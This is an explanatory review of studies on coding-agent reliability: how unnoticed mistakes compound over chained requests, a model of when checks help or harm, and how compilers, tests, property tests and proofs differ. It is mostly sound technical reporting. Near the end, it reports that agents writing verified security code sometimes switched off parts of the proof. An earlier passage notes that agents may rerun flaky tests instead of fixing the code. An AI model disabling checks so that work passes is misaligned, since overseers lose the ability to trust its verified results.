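In one project, for example, GPT-5.6 correctly wrote three decorators for request 8. Decorators are short labels that a programmer places above a function, here to register it as a command. Request 9 was to make the three also work when stacked on the same function. Working in a new conversation, GPT-5.6 saw from the project history that the decorators were new, concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and redesigned them. Stacking worked, but two of the decorators no longer registered a command when used alone. The agent's checks passed, but the two hidden tests from request 8 kept failing for the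 rest of the chain. Five of the ten models passed request 9 on the first attempt.

### Agent-written code or broken code?

Chains might go wrong because agents write tangled code that is hard to extend, or because they leave mistakes in it. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta gave each model the same request on two versions of a project. Developers had written all the earlier changes in one version, while the model had written them in the other, retrying until each change passed the hidden tests.

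Agents did almost as well on their own confirmed code. Across eleven models, they scored about one point worse on average, with results ranging from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. The difference was clearly different from zero for only three models, which scored 3 to 4 points worse. It did not grow consistently between 4 and 14 requests. However, the comparison leaves out the hardest cases, because each model failed to produce a usable confirmed version for 40 to 64 of the 140 projects. Agents may write worse code to build on in those projects.

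The researchers then had five models continue from a silent miss. They counted only failures in the next request's own tests to avoid counting the old failure twice.

| Model | Next request fails after verified work | After a silent miss | Same requests on the developers' code | After a repaired miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% | 5.1% |
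| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | not tested | 12.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not tested | 8.5% |

The failure rate rises by an average of 18 points after a silent miss, but as in the example of hopeless and easy runs, some of that rise reflects difficulty, because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder whatever code they start from. The column for the developers' code corrects for this by showing how the same model did on the same requests when it started from a correct project. Failure was still 1.7 to 4.5 times as common on the broken code, with differences of 9, 15 and 19 points. The 9-point difference, for Claude Fable 5, could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2 to 20. The researchers made only two attempts per starting point on the developers' code and used different settings for two of the three models, so the direction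 of the effect is more certain than its size.

Oddly, the damage extended beyond the faulty code. The difference was still 14 to 26 points when the next request did not touch the code involved in the missed request, though the intervals were very wide. A project where tests caught one of an agent's mistakes may well contain others that the tests missed.

Starting a new conversation did not help. Cuadron and Gupta gave three of the models the same broken project without the conversation that had produced it. Fable 5 failed the next request 4 points more often than when it continued the old conversation, and the other two models did about the same either way. If the record of past errors were the main problem, as it was with Sinha and colleagues' running totals, erasing it should have lowered the failure rate. It did not, so the harm comes from the mistake in the code itself.

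Pass rates were lower on projects with more outstanding failures. In the main runs, Claude Opus 5 passed 95.8% of requests on a project with no outstanding failures, 92.2% with one, 86.0% with two and 61.1% with three or more. Chains with several failures are also harder, so these figures don't measure how much each further mistake lowers the pass rate.

Agents seldom repaired the damage unprompted. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the first attempts, only 27% ever passed again, with individual models ranging from 14% to 33%. Repairs usually came within one or two requests, so a failure that lasted longer tended to be permanent. When told once that verification had failed, the five models in the table repaired 29–45% of their misses. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as often as it did after work that had been right from the start. The repaired misses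 may have been the milder ones, but the result fits the other evidence that later work suffers when faults are left uncorrected.

### How far the result carries

The projects are all small and mainly Python, and half had no more than 424 lines of code when their first chain began. About 73% of requests used a function, class or module that an earlier request had introduced, but the longest line of such dependencies in a typical chain was only 6 links out of a possible 19. A mistake could spread further in a large system where everything depends on one data model, although large systems also tend to have more tests and more people looking at the code.

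Some of the failures may be due to flawed tests. A language model re-ran suspicious cases and judged that the hidden test was stricter than the specification, or conflicted with it, in 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (about one in six). If the same share of first failures is due to such tests, removing those failures would raise the strict rate from just under 40% to about 46%. No person has yet reviewed the specifications, though another model or another attempt had passed nearly all of the re-examined requests.

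Hiding every test is also harsher than normal practice, because a development team usually stores the tests for finished work in the project, where the next agent can run them. In the comparison of human and agent code, seeing the tests of earlier requests raised Fable 5's and GPT-5.6's success on the next request by 4 to 5 percentage points, at a stage where only 5–7% had been failing. Part of the gain came from names and conventions that the tests revealed. Old tests can also mislead an agent. Fable 5 broke two of its own finished requests in one project by changing the code to satisfy outdated tests that the developers had since rewritten.

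Three Claude models could also reproduce 14–19% of sampled code changes from these projects almost word for word. They did not complete a measurably larger share of chains in the projects they had memorised, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of about ten percentage points.

### One feature in several stages

Wang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) ran a similar experiment in *FEATUREARC*, with bigger steps that depended more closely on each other. They took 73 features from 53 projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go, and split each feature's history into two to ten stages, each of which extends the feature. In one task, the agent first writes a command that starts a job, then one that starts a job and waits for it, then adds support for files. The median stage changed 426 lines in the developers' version, compared with 73 for a BOBA request. The agent keeps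 a single conversation throughout and, as in BOBA, receives no test results.

Ten agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but 28.5% of their finished features passed all the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 83.6% and 49.3%. Compounding again accounts for most of the drop. Agents that had passed every stage so far passed the next about 70% of the time. Combined with the first-stage rate, this means a feature of average length, 3.6 stages, would be expected to pass every stage about 25% of the time.

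Recovery was much rarer than in BOBA. Of the 525 runs in which some stage failed, only 14 (2.7%) ended with a working feature, compared with about a fifth of BOBA's broken chains. The strict and lenient measures therefore give almost the same result here. Of the 730 runs, 205 passed every stage and 208 had a working feature at the end.

Agents that passed a stage went on to pass the next stage's new tests 70.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% for agents that failed it. Among agents facing the same stage of the same feature, the rates were 72.6% and 29.0%, so hard stages do not explain the difference. However, this comparison does not correct for stronger agents being more likely to have passed the previous stage. The BOBA experiments correct for this by comparing each model with itself.

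Wang and colleagues also found that an inherited defect contributed to 72.9% of failed later stages and was the sole cause of 47.1%. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Three language models assigned these labels, and one of them, a Tencent model, was also among the agents tested. The first author checked 90 of the inheritance labels without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed with the models on all of them.

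New regressions look like a minor problem in FeatureArc. When every stage had passed its own new tests, the finished feature failed its tests in 7.3% of runs. When the finished feature worked, the agent had damaged something else in the project in 3.3% of runs. In BOBA, by contrast, regressions were 44% of first failures.

The benchmarks' results are closer than these figures suggest because the percentages have different denominators. FeatureArc's are shares of runs that had otherwise gone well, while BOBA's 44% is a share of failures. Agents in BOBA broke working code on about 2.5% of requests. At that rate, roughly 9% of chains would contain a regression after 3.6 requests, close to FeatureArc's result, and a large minority would after 20. Regressions matter more in BOBA mainly because its chains are longer and agents initially get so few of its smaller requests wrong.

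Inherited defects do more damage in FeatureArc, where 77% of stages after a failure also fail, compared with 22–30% of requests in BOBA. This difference is expected, because a FeatureArc stage usually needs the previous one to work, while only 29% of BOBA's requests use something introduced by the request just before them. A developer splitting up a job can expect an unnoticed mistake to do more damage when each part extends the last than when the parts only share a project.

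Length alone seems to do little harm in either benchmark. In FeatureArc, agents that had passed every earlier stage succeeded at 67–78% of later stages, with no decline as the feature grew. Success was 5 or 6 percentage points lower when the harness had summarised the older conversation to save space, compared with 48 points lower after a failed previous stage.

Testing only the latest piece of work misses much of this damage. In FeatureArc, a quarter of the runs that passed the last stage's tests produced a feature that did not work as a whole. In BOBA, agents passed the tests for the twentieth request in 84–94% of chains, but in 29–55% of those chains a test from an earlier request or from the original project was still failing.

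## How good must a check be to improve reliability?

In BOBA and FeatureArc, agents kept building on faults that nobody had pointed out to them. A check after each step would point out some of these faults. It would also reject some correct work, and an agent that is wrongly told to fix something may spoil it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes this trade-off with four rates:

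- the catch rate c, the share of wrong steps that the check flags
- the repair rate r, the share of flagged errors that the agent then fixes
- the false-alarm rate f, the share of correct steps that the check flags
- the breakage rate b, the share of false alarms after which the agent damages correct work

A checked step can end up right in two ways. The agent may do it correctly (probability p) and not damage it after a false alarm (probability 1 − fb). Or the agent may get it wrong (probability 1 − p), after which the check flags the error and the agent repairs it (probability cr). The chance that the step is right after the check is therefore

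p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Gorman's formula, C + (1 − C)P, is the special case in which the agent fixes every error that the check catches and false alarms do no harm. In general, the check improves reliability only if it leads to more repairs than breakages:

(1 − p)cr > pfb

Suppose an agent gets 95% of its steps right. A check catches 80% of the errors, and the agent repairs 75% of those. The check also wrongly flags 5% of the correct steps, and the agent breaks one in five of those. Out of 10,000 steps, 500 start wrong and the agent repairs 300 of them. The other 9,500 start right and the agent breaks 95. Success per step rises to 97.05%, and the chance of getting twenty steps right in a row rises from 36% to 55%.

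### The same check on a stronger model

If the agent gets 99% of steps right, the same check makes it less reliable. Only 100 of the 10,000 steps start wrong, so the agent repairs 60 but damages 99 correct ones.

| Success per step, unchecked | Success per step, checked | 20 steps, unchecked | 20 steps, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.1% | 12% | 37% |
| 95% | 97.05% | 36% | 55% |
| 98% | 98.2% | 67% | 70% |
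| 99% | 98.6% | 82% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 98% | 81% |

The break-even point is cr/(cr + fb), which is 98.4% here. As long as the four rates stay the same, repeating the check moves the success rate closer to 98.4%, from above or below, but never past it.

According to Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, a check improves reliability only if the share of wrong work it corrects is at least p/(1 − p) times the share of correct work it damages, where p is the share of work the agent gets right before the check. This multiplier is 3 for an agent that is right 75% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When it also received material from a second model, it broke 100. At the lower damage rate, about 8%, revising every program could not improve the reliability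 of an agent that is right more than 93% of the time, even if the revision fixed every wrong program. Reitich used small open-weight models that are far behind today's best, so these damage rates are probably out of date.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence of harm from a bad check in repository work. One agent wrote a test for each bug report in SWE-bench Verified without seeing any attempted fix, and the harness kept the test only if it failed on the unrepaired code. A second agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B, then revised its own fix for up to five rounds. The harness submitted the fix as soon as it passed the test.

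Without any such test, the repair agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs. Tests written by the same Qwen model lowered the rate to 57.3%, tests by GPT-5.6 raised it to 65.3%, and the benchmark's hidden tests raised it to 69.4%. Qwen produced a test that failed on the broken code and passed on the developers' fix for only 22% of the bugs, compared with 88% for GPT-5.6. A test that rejects the developers' fix will probably reject other correct fixes.

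However, GPT-5.6's tests helped GPT-5.6 itself about as much as they helped the weaker Qwen. With them, GPT-5.6 fixed 85.7% of the bugs, up 4.2 points from 81.5% unaided. Because it had far fewer failures left to fix, it recovered a larger share of them, 23% compared with Qwen's 11%. The table above keeps all four rates fixed as the model improves, but in practice they change too.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these changes for ten agents doing command-line tasks. The researchers replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution, scored that solution with the official grader, and compared the score with the result of the agent's own first round of checks. On average, the agents caught 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they caught. Their false-alarm rate on correct solutions was just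 under 10%.

Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the ten models, caught 70% of its wrong solutions but repaired only 24% of the ones it caught. GPT-5.5 caught 50% and repaired 75% of those. Multiplying the two rates shows that GPT-5.5 fixed a larger share of its wrong solutions (37%, compared with 16% for Qwen3.5-9B) even though it caught a smaller share. Still, passing an agent's own checks was weak evidence that a solution was correct. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct, largely because only 32% of first solutions were correct.

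### A cautious check on spreadsheets

The study tests an AI business analyst sold by Leni, the company Dastidar founded. When the analyst edits a spreadsheet, Claude Opus 4.6 makes the changes, the office program LibreOffice recalculates every formula, and separate code reads the values back. A small model trained for this task compares the values with the request. If it flags a discrepancy, Claude tries to fix it, for at most two rounds.

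On 397 benchmark tasks, the check flagged eight spreadsheets. All eight were wrong, and Claude repaired six. The check missed the other 32 wrong spreadsheets and raised no false alarms on the 357 correct ones. The catch rate was therefore 20% and the repair rate 75%. About 10% of the spreadsheets were wrong before the check, so the formula gives a gain of 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75, or 1.5 percentage points.

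The full Leni system scored 91.25%, 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 alone. Prompting and scaffolding (the tools and fixed procedures around the model) accounted for 9.5 of these points, and the checking step for the other 1.5. The 1.5-point figure is more certain because it comes from counting the six tasks that the checking step rescued. The 9.5-point figure comes from comparing Leni with a public leaderboard entry that used a three-line prompt, and the full system's score comes from a single run.

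The four rates also show that flagging more errors would have helped more than repairing more of those already flagged. Repairing every flagged error would have rescued two more tasks, while flagging every error, at the same repair rate, would have rescued 24 more, or six percentage points.

Five passes of a check with a 20% catch rate would catch 67% of errors if each miss were independent of the others. But *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the chance of missing an error depends largely on the error itself. It models some mistakes as ones that a generator tends to make and its verifier tends to overlook. Further checks with the same blind spot would miss those mistakes again. A different kind of check is more likely to help, which seems to be why Leni's use of a separate model for the comparison matters.

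### One message: "verification failed"

Cuadron and Gupta measured how much a nearly ideal check would help. They used BOBA's hidden tests as the check, since these catch every error the benchmark counts and raise no false alarms. Whenever a test failed after a request, the agent got one repair round in a new conversation. It received the specification and a message that verification had failed, without details of what was wrong. The chain then went on to the next request whether or not the repair had worked.

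Across the ten models, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and GPT-5.6 only 1, and for three of the ten the gain could be due to chance. The repair rounds also increased the share of chains in which at least one working test broke, by 3 to 9 points for every model. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent has to relearn the code before it can fix it.

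They also ran a version with five models in which the agent stayed in one conversation for the whole chain. Here a chain counted as complete only if every request passed, either at once or after its one repair round. This is close to the situation the formula describes, with c = 1 and f = 0. Each model's unchecked completion rate gives its success rate per request, which together with its measured repair rate predicts its completion rate on checked chains.

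| Model | Chains completed, unchecked | Repair rate | Predicted with the check | Measured with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.7% | 44.6% | 79% | 77.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.1% | 45.4% | 70% | 68.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.2% | 29.4% | 60% | at least 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 43.9% | 30.0% | 56% | 59.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27.9% | 37.4% | 45% | 41.4% |

The predictions are all within about four points of the results, which suggests that the gains compound over twenty requests roughly as the formula implies. The test isn't fully independent, though, because the repair rates come from many of the same mistakes. The results also show that reliability depends heavily on the repair rate, even when the check misses nothing.

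A more informative message raises the repair rate. When the message also named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 repaired 46% of its mistakes in one round instead of 30%, and Kimi K3 did almost the same. With the bare message repeated after each failed repair, the models took about three rounds to reach that level. After eight rounds, the two models had repaired 54% and 59%, and no round after the fourth added more than about two points. Each mistake they never repaired took more than 70 model calls, compared with fewer than 20 for a typical repaired one.

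Naming the failed tests mattered even more when the agent made the repair in a new conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its mistakes when it knew which tests had failed, 17% after one bare message and 29% after four. But the agents also changed more code when they had the names. Opus 5.5 broke a working test in 12% of rounds with the names and in 7% of rounds with the bare message.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar side effect on 75 real Python bugs. A plain retry by GPT-5.4-mini fixed 29.8% of its failed attempts. Adding a record of the failure raised this by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, though none of the gains was statistically significant. Retries that had seen the earlier test results were more likely to fail other tests that the correct fix passes, which reduced the apparent gain.

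### False alarms

To measure how much harm false alarms do, Cuadron and Gupta sent the "verification failed" message after every wrong submission and a random share of correct ones. They used 100 chains, and the agents again stayed in one conversation.

| Correct submissions rejected | GPT-6 Astra, chains completed | GPT-5.6, chains completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 49% | 44% |
| None | 64% | 60% |
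| 10% | 64% | 58% |
| 20% | 58% | 54% |
| 30% | 61% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 49% |
| 50% | 53% | 47% |

With 100 chains per cell, differences of a few points may be noise, but the overall decline is clear. Rejecting one correct submission in ten barely reduced the gain, and rejecting half of them eliminated most of it.

The agents tolerated so many false alarms because they seldom broke correct code. They almost always changed it, but the changed version failed in only 1.4% of cases for GPT-5.6 and 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra. With breakage that low, the formula gives a break-even false-alarm rate above 80% for both models. Wasted work was the bigger problem. When half of the correct submissions triggered an alarm, needless repair rounds took up about a third of all model calls.

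Agents broke working tests more often when each repair started in a new conversation. In the cells with final results, they broke a working test in 3.5% to 11.4% of false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model on the benchmark, completed 69% of these chains without a check, 76% with a perfect check and 67% when the check also rejected half of its correct work. The share of its chains with a regression was 20%, 28% and 44% in the same three conditions. A strong agent has few errors to repair and a lot of correct work that repairs can break, so the break-even condition should start to matter for agents this strong.

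A team using an imperfect check can therefore limit the harm by making the check more precise or by making false alarms less destructive. False alarms seem to do less damage when the agent that did the work answers the check's complaints while it still has the context.

### When to check

An early check prevents the agent from building on a mistake, as agents did in BOBA. Checking only at the end leaves more damage to find and undo, and the agent may have lost the relevant context by then. When told which tests failed, GPT-5.6 repaired 46% of its mistakes in the original conversation and 28% in a new one. Kimi K3 repaired 47% and 33%. The two sets of mistakes were not identical, so the lost context may explain only part of the difference.

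Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out the cost of waiting for an agent that starts again from the last accepted point whenever a check fails. Suppose a job has n steps, each goes wrong with probability ε, and a perfect check costs as much as v steps. If the agent checks after every k steps, the expected cost of finishing is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + v)(1 − ε)^(−k)

The last factor is the average number of attempts needed to get k steps right in a row, and it grows exponentially with k. The table gives the work required, measured in steps, when 1% of steps go wrong and a check takes as much work as one step.

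| When the agent checks | 100-step job | 500-step job |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 202 | 1,010 |
| After every 10 steps | 122 | 608 |
| Only at the end | 276 | about 76,000 |

Checking every step is wasteful when errors are rare. The most efficient interval between checks is close to √(v/ε), or ten steps in this example. If the error rate falls by a factor of 100, the interval becomes ten times longer. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of people confirming an agent's work. In a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule has a confirmation at nearly every step when the agent gets at most 70% of steps right, and the number of confirmations drops sharply as reliability rises.

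Zhao and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. They chose in advance to check every four steps, based on an error rate of 4.9% and a check that cost slightly less than a step. The agent completed 99 of 100 chains with these checks, at the predicted cost, and 51 of 100 in a separate set without checks. The rule assumes that a fresh attempt has the same chance of success as any other, but coding agents often fail the same task every time, and restarting from a saved version won't help with a step the agent cannot do.

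Checking can also come too early. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that browse the web and operate desktop programs, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. Interrupting at every error would have wasted effort on about half of them. However, a wrong click usually shows on the screen, while a coding mistake can stay hidden if no test exposes it. Rahman and colleagues' agents seldom noticed a mistake without an error message. A sensible time for an outside check on a coding agent is when it submits a piece of work, after it has had a chance to correct its own mistakes and before the next request builds on the result.

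## What do automated tests catch, and what do they miss?

The checks available when an agent submits its work range from a type checker, which takes seconds, to a machine-checked proof, which is often much longer than the program itself. AddMinimumRungs, a small function used in *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), shows how they differ. It takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a person can climb, and returns the smallest number of extra rungs needed so that no step is too long.

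A gap of g with a longest step of d needs (g − 1)/d extra rungs, rounded down. For example, a gap of 10 with a longest step of 5 needs one, halfway up. If an agent writes g/d, rounded down, instead, the answer is still right for most gaps, such as a gap of 11, which needs two rungs. But when the gap is an exact multiple of the step, the function adds one rung too many.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Main cost | Does it catch the ladder mistake? |
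|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | Each operation gets the kind of value it expects | Seconds of computing | No |
| Unit test | The function gives the expected answer on chosen inputs | Working out each right answer | Only with an exact multiple and the right expected answer |
| End-to-end test | One user's path through the running program works | Slow runs, upkeep, random failures | Only if the path includes such a ladder |
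| Property test | A general rule held on thousands of generated inputs | Finding a rule that wrong code would break | Yes, if the rule forbids spare rungs |
| Differential test | The program matched a reference on every input tried | A trusted reference program | Yes, unless the reference has the same mistake |
| Proof | The code meets its specification on every valid input | Writing the specification and the proof | Yes, if the specification gives the right count |

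### Compilers and type checkers

Compilers and type checkers examine a program without running it. They can find a misspelled function name, or text where a number belongs, even in a line that no test runs. But they accept the ladder mistake, because g/d and (g − 1)/d are both whole numbers.

A compiler would catch few of the mistakes that remain when an agent submits its code. Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 label the causes of all 4,787 failed requests in BOBA. Syntax errors, edits to the wrong file, unverified assumptions and gaps in knowledge together made up 4.4%. In 14% of failures the agent had left out part of the specification, in 11% it had written the wrong logic, and in 7% it had not connected the new code to the part of the program that needed it. These shares are rough, since two model judges chose the same label for only 55% of an earlier sample.

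### Unit tests, and who writes them

A unit test calls one function with a chosen input and compares the result with the answer its author expects. It usually runs in a fraction of a second and shows which function is at fault, but it covers only the inputs its author thought of. For example, the wrong ladder formula passes tests for gaps of 11, 12, 13 and 14 when the longest step is 5.

The test can also contain the same mistake as the code. An agent that wrongly calculates that a gap of 10 needs 10/5 = 2 rungs will write a test that expects 2, which the wrong function passes and a correct one would fail. An agent that overlooked exact multiples when writing the function will probably overlook them again when choosing test inputs.

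Agents nonetheless test their own work almost every time. Luo and colleagues studied ten agents on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in September 2026 and found that the agents ran some check after 99.5% of their first complete solutions. In one example, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start, and included its own small parser for the database's address. Before finishing, it tried an address with a port number, saw that the parser had put the port in the database's name, and switched to an existing library.

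When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the agents missed about 40% of their wrong solutions and repaired only about half of those they caught.

The 93% figure is high largely because few first solutions were correct, so there was little correct work to flag by mistake. If 90% had been correct, with the same catch and false-alarm rates, only about 40% of error reports would have been right. A clean result would have been right about 95% of the time, compared with 52% in the study. A team that switches to a stronger model should therefore trust its self-checks more when they pass and less when they fail.

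Agents' success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between their first complete solution and their final one. Across the ten models, the repair rate also had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy, although a generally stronger model would do better on both. A training experiment provides better evidence. Luo and colleagues let three small Qwen models produce solutions, had a stronger model check and repair them, and trained the small models on the successful continuations. The small models' scores rose by 10 to 17 points, 4 to 9 points more than from training on the stronger model's complete runs.

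BOBA shows that a passing self-test is weak evidence that a submission is correct. Cuadron and Gupta examined 55,487 submissions and found that agents had run tests before 97% of them. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, and 59% of the failed submissions followed a passing run. These figures imply that about 61% of all submissions followed a passing run and that the rest failed about 9% of the time, so a passing run lowered the risk of failure by roughly a tenth. Cuadron and Gupta's explanation is that agents "test what they wrote, not what was asked".

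The two studies are compatible. An agent typically works until its own tests pass, so the mistakes that remain when it submits are mainly ones those tests could not catch.

Having someone else write the tests removes part of the problem. In the ExecCritic experiment, tests written this way raised the share of bugs GPT-5.6 fixed by about four percentage points, though some of that gain may come from the extra rounds of revision. A second agent can still misread an ambiguous request in the same way as the first.

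### End-to-end tests

An end-to-end test operates the finished program as a user would. For a shop that sells ladder parts, it might open the website, enter a ladder's measurements, order the rungs and check that a confirmation appears. This would reveal that the program never calls a new function, which a unit test can miss because it calls the function directly. The end-to-end test would probably miss a bug that adds an extra rung when the ladder's length is an exact multiple of the rung spacing, unless the test included such a length and its author knew the right count.

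Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends end-to-end tests above all others because they are hard to fool and show which step broke. The article is Anthropic's description of how it builds its own coding agent, so it is better evidence of what the company does and recommends than of how well those practices work. Osmani reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code, and that a developer can supervise only one or two agents at a time without automatic checks, but dozens or hundreds with them. *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills*, another Anthropic guide, describes team members chaining prepared instructions for finding bugs, simplifying the change and then verifying it.

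Osmani also warns that if a test sometimes fails for no reason, the agent learns to run it again instead of fixing the code, and that if tests are slow, the agent runs them less often and on larger batches of changes, which makes a fault harder to locate. End-to-end tests are especially prone to both problems, because they depend on browsers, networks and timing. Osmani therefore suggests giving the agent tools to start, operate and inspect the real program, and writing a rule for any failure that keeps recurring.

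### Property tests and differential tests

A property test replaces individual expected answers with a rule that should always hold. To use Osmani's examples, the rule might be that decoding an encoded message returns the original, that an account balance never goes negative, or that running a migration twice has the same effect as running it once. A library then generates thousands of inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. Because the library picks the inputs, they don't depend on which cases the agent would have included.

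The rule must also be one that the error violates. Suppose a ladder has a single rung at height g, and d is the largest allowed distance between rungs. One rule is that k extra rungs must be enough, so (k + 1)d must be at least g. The wrong formula always satisfies this rule, since its only error is to add too many rungs. A second rule is that no extra rung may be unnecessary, so kd must be less than g whenever k is above zero. With g = 10 and d = 5, the function returns k = 2, which violates this rule because 2 × 5 is not less than 10.

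The range of inputs matters too. If the library draws the longest step from 1 to 100 and the height from a much larger range, the height is an exact multiple of the step in about one ladder in 20, and a thousand tries will almost certainly include one. If it draws both uniformly from 1 to a billion, the chance is about one in 50 million per try. Random data also tends to be invalid, so a naive test of a file reader mostly checks that the program rejects invalid files.

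Agents can use this technique on code they did not write. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out which rules a library's functions should obey, then tests whether they do. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages. The researchers had to validate the bugs extensively by hand, and maintainers have fixed several.

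A rule can also reflect the agent's misunderstanding. A program that writes dates with the month first and reads them back the same way passes a round-trip test, even if every other program that receives its files reads the first number as the day.

A differential test avoids this by comparing the program's output with that of a second program. For the ladder, the second program could simulate climbing from the floor, adding a rung whenever the next one is out of reach and counting the rungs it adds. It would be slow but easy to get right, and its answer would differ from g/d the first time the gap g was an exact multiple of d.

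When a team rewrites an old system, the old version can serve as the reference. Osmani suggests feeding both versions random inputs or a sample of real traffic and comparing their outputs, ignoring harmless differences such as spacing and keeping a list of intended changes. Any bug in the old system then counts as correct behavior, which may or may not be what its users want. A new feature usually has no such reference.

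### A proof of the wrong specification

A proof covers every valid input, including those that all of these tests leave untried. The developer writes a precondition describing the valid inputs and a postcondition describing what the result must satisfy. In a language such as Dafny, an automatic solver then tries to show that the code always meets the postcondition. The developer often has to supply intermediate facts, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats.

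A public benchmark specifies AddMinimumRungs with a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition requires at least one rung, positive heights in increasing order and a longest step of at least 1. The postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. Dafny proves that the correct function meets this postcondition, but it would also accept the g/d version. Silva and colleagues automatically found a version that returns 0 for every input and still passes. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the correct function returns 462 and their version returns 0.

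Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To certify that a specification is weak, they supply a second program that Dafny also proves meets the specification, plus an input for which the two programs give different outputs. To certify that it is strong, they have Dafny prove that any two permitted outputs for the same input must be equal.

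Of 3,910 functions proved to meet their specifications in two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. The benchmarks often labelled weak specifications as strong. In one of them, VeriEquivBench, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak, counting only files with a single function. The ladder specification was one of the mislabelled specifications.

A weak specification is sometimes appropriate. For example, a route planner's specification should allow any of several equally short routes. A strong specification can still be wrong. If someone wrongly defines the number of rungs as g/d, the specification permits exactly one answer for every ladder, and Dafny would prove the wrong function correct. A person, or some independent source of answers, still has to compare the specification with what the user wanted.

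### Agents that prove their own code

Agents are now good enough at proof for formal verification to matter in practice. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that verified 725 of the 782 programs in the DafnyBench benchmark. The paper also reports that passing verification and passing tests measure different aspects of the code.

Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing both the code and the proofs for 43 projects in Lean, a language whose checker verifies each step of a proof. People had written or reviewed the 2,705 specifications in advance. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects in the 90 minutes allowed. Its failures were concentrated, with more than ten specifications left in nine of the 16 unfinished projects, often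 because the agent had missed a few facts that they all depended on.

The proofs were much longer than the programs. After half an hour, GPT-5.5 had settled on a median of 65 lines of code, and by the end it had written 1,077 lines of proof. In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. They proved all 250 specifications when they could do this, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original algorithm. Giving up efficiency for a proof makes sense for an account ledger, but perhaps not for code that has to be fast.

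*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a 77,700-line collection of security software, nearly all written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proof. The prover confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements on which the proofs rest. For a few components, such as the AES cipher, the proofs show that the code computes the right function. For most of the others, including every network protocol, they show only that the code never overflows, reads uninitialised data or goes outside its memory.

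Two bugs got through. In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, the agent always packed two bits into each number. This is correct for the smallest version, which passed its published test cases, but wrong for the larger versions, whose test cases exposed the bug. In the SSH protocol for remote login, the agent put two inputs to a key calculation in the wrong order. The proofs passed and Philipp's program connected to OpenSSH, the standard implementation, but the first encrypted message failed. No specification had mentioned the order, so the prover could not check it.

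The weaker checks caught these bugs because other people had published the FrodoKEM test cases and written OpenSSH, so neither depended on the agent's reading of the standard. If an agent writes the specification along with the code, a person must still compare the specification with the standard. In this project, a person also had to watch for agents that switched off parts of the proof.

The supervision took little time, though. FrodoKEM needed about six hours of a person's time, while a junior developer took six weeks on a similar implementation, roughly forty times as long. Philipp puts the saving at nearer twentyfold after counting the time spent on review and on building up the agent's instructions, but both figures come from a single comparison.

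A proof also depends on software outside the program. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs. According to extracts in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. They did reveal two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

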